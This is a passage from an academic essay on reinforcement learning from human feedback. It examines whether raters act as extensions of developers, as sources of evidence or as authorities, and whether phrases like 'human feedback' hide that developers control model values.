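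Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many ratings express real preferences, so in effect they object to the word "preferences". If they are right, the question of whose preferences a model follows may sometimes have no answer.

### Three things a rater might be doing

These critics mostly treat a developer's control over its raters as a problem, but Coyne asks when that control is appropriate. The answer depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have, because designers must take ratings more seriously in some roles than in others.

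- **Extension.** If the designers think a rater got something wrong, they have no reason not to overrule that rater.
- **Evidence.** A rating gives the designers a reason to believe something, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. It would be irrational for them to ignore it, but they may outweigh it with better evidence.
- **Authority.** A rating gives the designers a reason to act, whether or not they think it is correct. Its force comes from who the raters are.

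Raters might have to decide, for example, whether a joke about a religion is too offensive for a chatbot. If they act as an extension of the company, they ask what the company would say. If they provide evidence, they report how people would take the joke, and the company may disregard them if it has a better poll. If they have authority, the company has agreed to accept their decision and may not overrule them because of a better poll.

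Nobody gains authority over a chatbot just by taking a job as a rater. Coyne thinks a group of raters could have it, as a "mini-legislature", if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed, at least implicitly, to give them that role.

Each role calls for a different pipeline:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
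|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels or against each other | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Against each other | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement of either kind | Keep the percentages |
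| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement of either kind | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Agreement among raters is a sensible check only if the question has one right answer. When raters are meant to represent a divided public, near-unanimity would suggest a problem with the sample.

How ratings should be combined also depends on what they are for. Suppose 60% of raters call an expression offensive. If the raters are extending the developer's judgment, the other 40% have probably made mistakes. But if their ratings are evidence of what the community thinks, the 60–40 split is the finding, and recording only "offensive" discards it. For facts, Coyne appeals to the kind of reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is independently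 more likely to be right than wrong. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But raters who have all studied the same guidelines aren't fully independent, so adding more of them improves accuracy less than this.

Coyne argues that extension and authority can't be combined, because authority requires independence from the developer, and extension removes it. Selection alone can remove that independence. In an invented example, a developer recruits 1,000 people who represent the public, 40% of whom share its view of how a chatbot should handle politics. It then screens them for agreement with its staff. The test covers other subjects too, so it passes 90% of those who share the developer's political view and 30% of those who don't. That leaves 360 people who share the view and 180 who don't, so the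 developer's side makes up two thirds of the group before anyone has rated an answer.

Evidence and authority go together more easily. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts choose jurors. Extension and evidence usually conflict, since a rater can't follow two standards at once, except when a developer only wants to know what a community thinks. The developer should then choose raters who know the community, even if they are nothing like its own staff.

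Coyne thinks who should decide depends on the question. Designers may settle a chatbot's tone, partly because they have property rights in the product. Raters with relevant knowledge should judge claims about medication, and the community's standards should determine what counts as offensive. But a representative group should have binding input on whether a chatbot takes a stance on political controversies. By that standard, OpenAI shouldn't have settled the 2023 guidelines on political topics itself, however fair they were. Its later public consultations don't meet the standard either, because OpenAI kept the final decision.

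With separate pipelines, someone must also decide how much each counts when their results conflict. Coyne acknowledges this and says that the same choice of roles applies to that decision. OpenAI's researchers made such a decision when they told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first.

### Doubts about how Coyne classifies real projects

Coyne classifies OpenAI's projects of 2019, 2020 and 2022 as extension. This is convincing because the researchers wrote that they were training models to fit their own judgments or preferences. Some of Coyne's other classifications are less convincing.

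One example is Sparrow, DeepMind's 2022 chatbot, whose raters judged whether a reply had broken a particular rule. Coyne classes these judgments as evidence because whether a reply offers financial advice, for instance, sounds like an objective matter. Kirk and colleagues cite the same project to illustrate the prescriptive approach. Both descriptions fit, because the researchers wrote the rules and the raters supplied evidence about whether replies broke them. Calling the ratings "evidence" therefore doesn't imply that the raters made the normative choices.

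Anthropic's 2022 assistant is a less clear case. Coyne also calls it evidence, and the researchers' hope for the "wisdom of the crowd" supports this. But Coyne treats the selection of raters for their sophisticated conversations as a test of expertise in complex questions, whereas the researchers gave a more practical reason. Coyne also says that Anthropic discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, but the researchers described the channel differently.

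Anthropic invited raters to interpret "harmless" freely, which also resembles what Coyne elsewhere describes as an exercise of authority, since a rater facing a hard, open-ended question may be deciding the answer rather than reporting it. Yet these raters, though they had a great deal of influence, lacked authority in Coyne's sense because nobody had chosen them to represent the public.

Coyne comes closest to describing this situation with the idea of "fragmentation", in which unclear instructions lead some raters to guess what the designers want and others to apply their own standards. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, whose raters had to look for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". But OpenAI defined those terms, and the raters it surveyed found the instructions clear, so Anthropic's project would have been a better example.

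The two examples of authority are the most doubtful. In the "jury learning" that Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for classifying toxic comments, the user decides which groups of annotators count and in what proportions. In a training method that Ramesh and colleagues described in 2024, the researchers chose a fairness rule that gives priority to the groups the model serves worst. Both methods can help minorities, but the annotators don't bind anybody because the user and the researchers make these choices.

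Although Coyne finds all three roles in the literature, the survey has no clear case of a chatbot whose raters could make decisions that its developer had to follow. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution came closer, but the company decided afterwards which of the public's principles to adopt. This strengthens the claim about where authority lies. A developer could in principle set up a process and then not intervene, but none of these developers did.

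### Misattribution and agency laundering

Coyne uses "misattribution" for any public account of RLHF that is inconsistent or doesn't match how the pipeline works. Coyne thinks this matters because independent raters give a company a defence. If its chatbot causes harm, the company can say it had good reason to trust the experts, but it can't honestly say this if it kept control of the decision.

Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced in 2019. It means obscuring one's moral responsibility by handing a task to a technology or process, so that others don't demand an explanation when things go wrong. A manager might do this by having software rank the staff and then telling those who lose their jobs that the computer chose them. In RLHF, raters would take the place of the computer. Coyne suggests "responsibility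 laundering" may be a better name here.

A developer is guilty of laundering its authority only if it kept control and led the public to think otherwise. Using the phrase "human feedback" misleads the public only if the phrase itself leads people to think that raters are in charge, which is the point in dispute. Coyne explains why misleading the public would be wrong but doesn't show that the phrase does so. Coyne also describes laundering as a risk without accusing any company of it. OpenAI's 2023 post about ChatGPT's reviewers was close to the opposite of laundering.

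### Replies to the charge

Most replies to the charge come from people who were writing about something else. The simplest reply is that researchers disclosed their role. Coyne quotes the passage in the InstructGPT paper about "our preferences" as proof that its raters extended the researchers' judgment, and Kirk and colleagues praise the same disclosure as an example of honest communication. The best evidence of the researchers' authority is therefore their own paper, which weakens the accusation that they hid it. But this reply covers only what they disclosed. A developer can admit that it wrote the guidelines without publishing them, so readers still wouldn't know what it had decided.

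A second reply is that "human feedback" names the source of a signal, not the person in charge. "Feedback" ordinarily suggests that someone else will decide what to do with it, as when a restaurant asks its customers for feedback. But describing a model as aligned with "human values" suggests that it has values people share. This reply therefore defends the name of the method better than the phrases that often surround it. Kirk and colleagues, like Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, criticize those phrases. Still, a reader who sees "human feedback" and "human values" in the same paragraph may not distinguish them.

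Researchers also distinguish how to align a model from whose values to use. Leike and others did so in 2018 when they called their approach agnostic about ethics. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments, defined an aligned AI in his essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"* as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. The definition doesn't specify who the operator should be. On this view, RLHF is a tool and isn't to blame for the choices a developer makes in using it.

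The distinction is sound, but anyone who draws it accepts the claim about where the authority lies. If the method doesn't determine the values, whoever uses it has to, as Lambert and colleagues conclude. The two questions also overlap in practice, because the method limits whose values a developer can represent, and how well. A model trained on a single score per answer can't give two opposed groups what each wants. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a choice between two answers doesn't let raters separate what they personally like from what they think would be good for the public.

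The last reply is that developers are in control and that this is defensible, because a developer stays fully responsible if raters only extend its judgment. Spreading authority around may create a "responsibility gap" in which nobody answers for harm. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote a 2021 passage in which Anthropic researchers took a similar view, writing that "those who deploy an AI will need to take responsibility" for how they define alignment.

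This is a good argument for having someone clearly in charge, though Coyne warns that letting an arbitrary few choose for everyone risks elitism and paternalism. Control doesn't guarantee clear responsibility either. At the annotation companies that Miceli and colleagues visited, clients made the final decisions, but several layers of reviewers, analysts and managers stood between them and the annotators. Hardly anyone recorded who had decided what, so responsibility for a label was difficult to trace. Anyone who defends developers' control on these grounds should also want developers to describe that control accurately, since the public can't hold a company responsible for choices it attributes to somebody else.

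### What companies told the public

The record only partly fits the pattern one would expect if companies concealed their authority, with public statements crediting the raters and research papers crediting the researchers.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), a paper that likens AI models to judges, quotes a sentence from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. The sentence says that OpenAI used "an existing technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback" to make its models safer, more helpful and more aligned. It doesn't mention the researchers, but the same announcement lists them and OpenAI's own policies among the influences on the model, which is consistent with the InstructGPT paper.

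Google described its former chatbot Bard in much the same way. Caputo quotes the company as saying that it used RLHF "to further improve Bard". Google's researchers had been more specific about LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. Kirk and colleagues report that the researchers defined safety by objectives "derived from Google's AI Principles", which identified the company as the source of the standard. The sentence about Bard omits this, but the difference is small because the sentence concerns a different model and contains nothing false.

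In other cases, the public statement was clearer. In a 2023 post for general readers, OpenAI said outright that it wrote its reviewers' guidelines, whereas the abstract of its InstructGPT paper referred only to "human intent". Anthropic's loose phrase, "Alignment with Human Values", was a heading in a research paper. In their discussion of alignment, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also take their examples of such language from research papers, not company announcements. Researchers and companies both used vague short phrases and were usually frank when they explained the process at length, so these examples don't show that research was candid and publicity misleading.

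None of these critics reports a study of what readers take "human feedback" to mean, so they offer no experimental evidence that the phrase misled anyone. The survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed asked people how they would instruct an AI, not who they thought was already instructing it. Miceli and colleagues interviewed people who worked in the industry.

Caputo writes that raters judge answers "according to a policy that tells them what to prefer", yet says in a footnote that raters have "enormous power to control how the AI behaves" because their preferences change its outputs. The footnote also quotes a phrase from a paper by Kirk and others, "the tyranny of the crowdworker". The language of human preferences may have led Caputo to overestimate the raters' power. But the footnote could also be a fair description of projects like Anthropic's in 2022, where raters did have a lot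 of influence.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the matter. Researchers could tell one group of people that a company trained its chatbot "with human feedback", tell another that the company paid raters to apply its guidelines, and then ask both groups who decided how the chatbot talks about abortion. The claim about concealment would have the evidence it now lacks if the first group named the raters or the public much more often, but would be hard to maintain if both groups mostly named the company.

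### Where people and organisations stand

Because the charge has two parts, the same person can accept one and doubt the other:

| Position | Claim about location | Claim about concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance | Ouyang and colleagues, for InstructGPT; OpenAI, in its later accounts of its guidelines and Model Spec; Anthropic, for its constitution; Coyne, for OpenAI's early projects; Miceli and colleagues, for image labelling | Nobody, for the words "human feedback"; Kirk and colleagues and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say something similar about "alignment" and "human values" |
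| Acceptance in practice | DeepMind, which wrote Sparrow's rules; Google and xAI, according to reports of their instructions to raters | Ouyang and colleagues, who warned readers not to mistake their raters' preferences for "human values" |
| Partial rejection | Caputo, who gives raters enormous power; Chalkidis and Buyl and colleagues, who find that raters have wide discretion | Kirk and colleagues, who praise the InstructGPT paper's disclosure |
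| Rejection | Nobody | Nobody by name |

Lambert and colleagues, Casper and colleagues and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues don't clearly belong in the second column. They agree that developers' choices affect what a model learns and that companies disclose too little about them, but they don't blame the method's name. Coyne is also hard to place there, because the idea of misattribution describes how a company could mislead the public, not whether any company has.

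None of these people and organisations has rejected the charge by name. They have had little occasion to, since critics rarely combine its two claims in a single statement. The developers also have little reason to deny the claim about where authority lies, now that OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents setting out how their models should behave.
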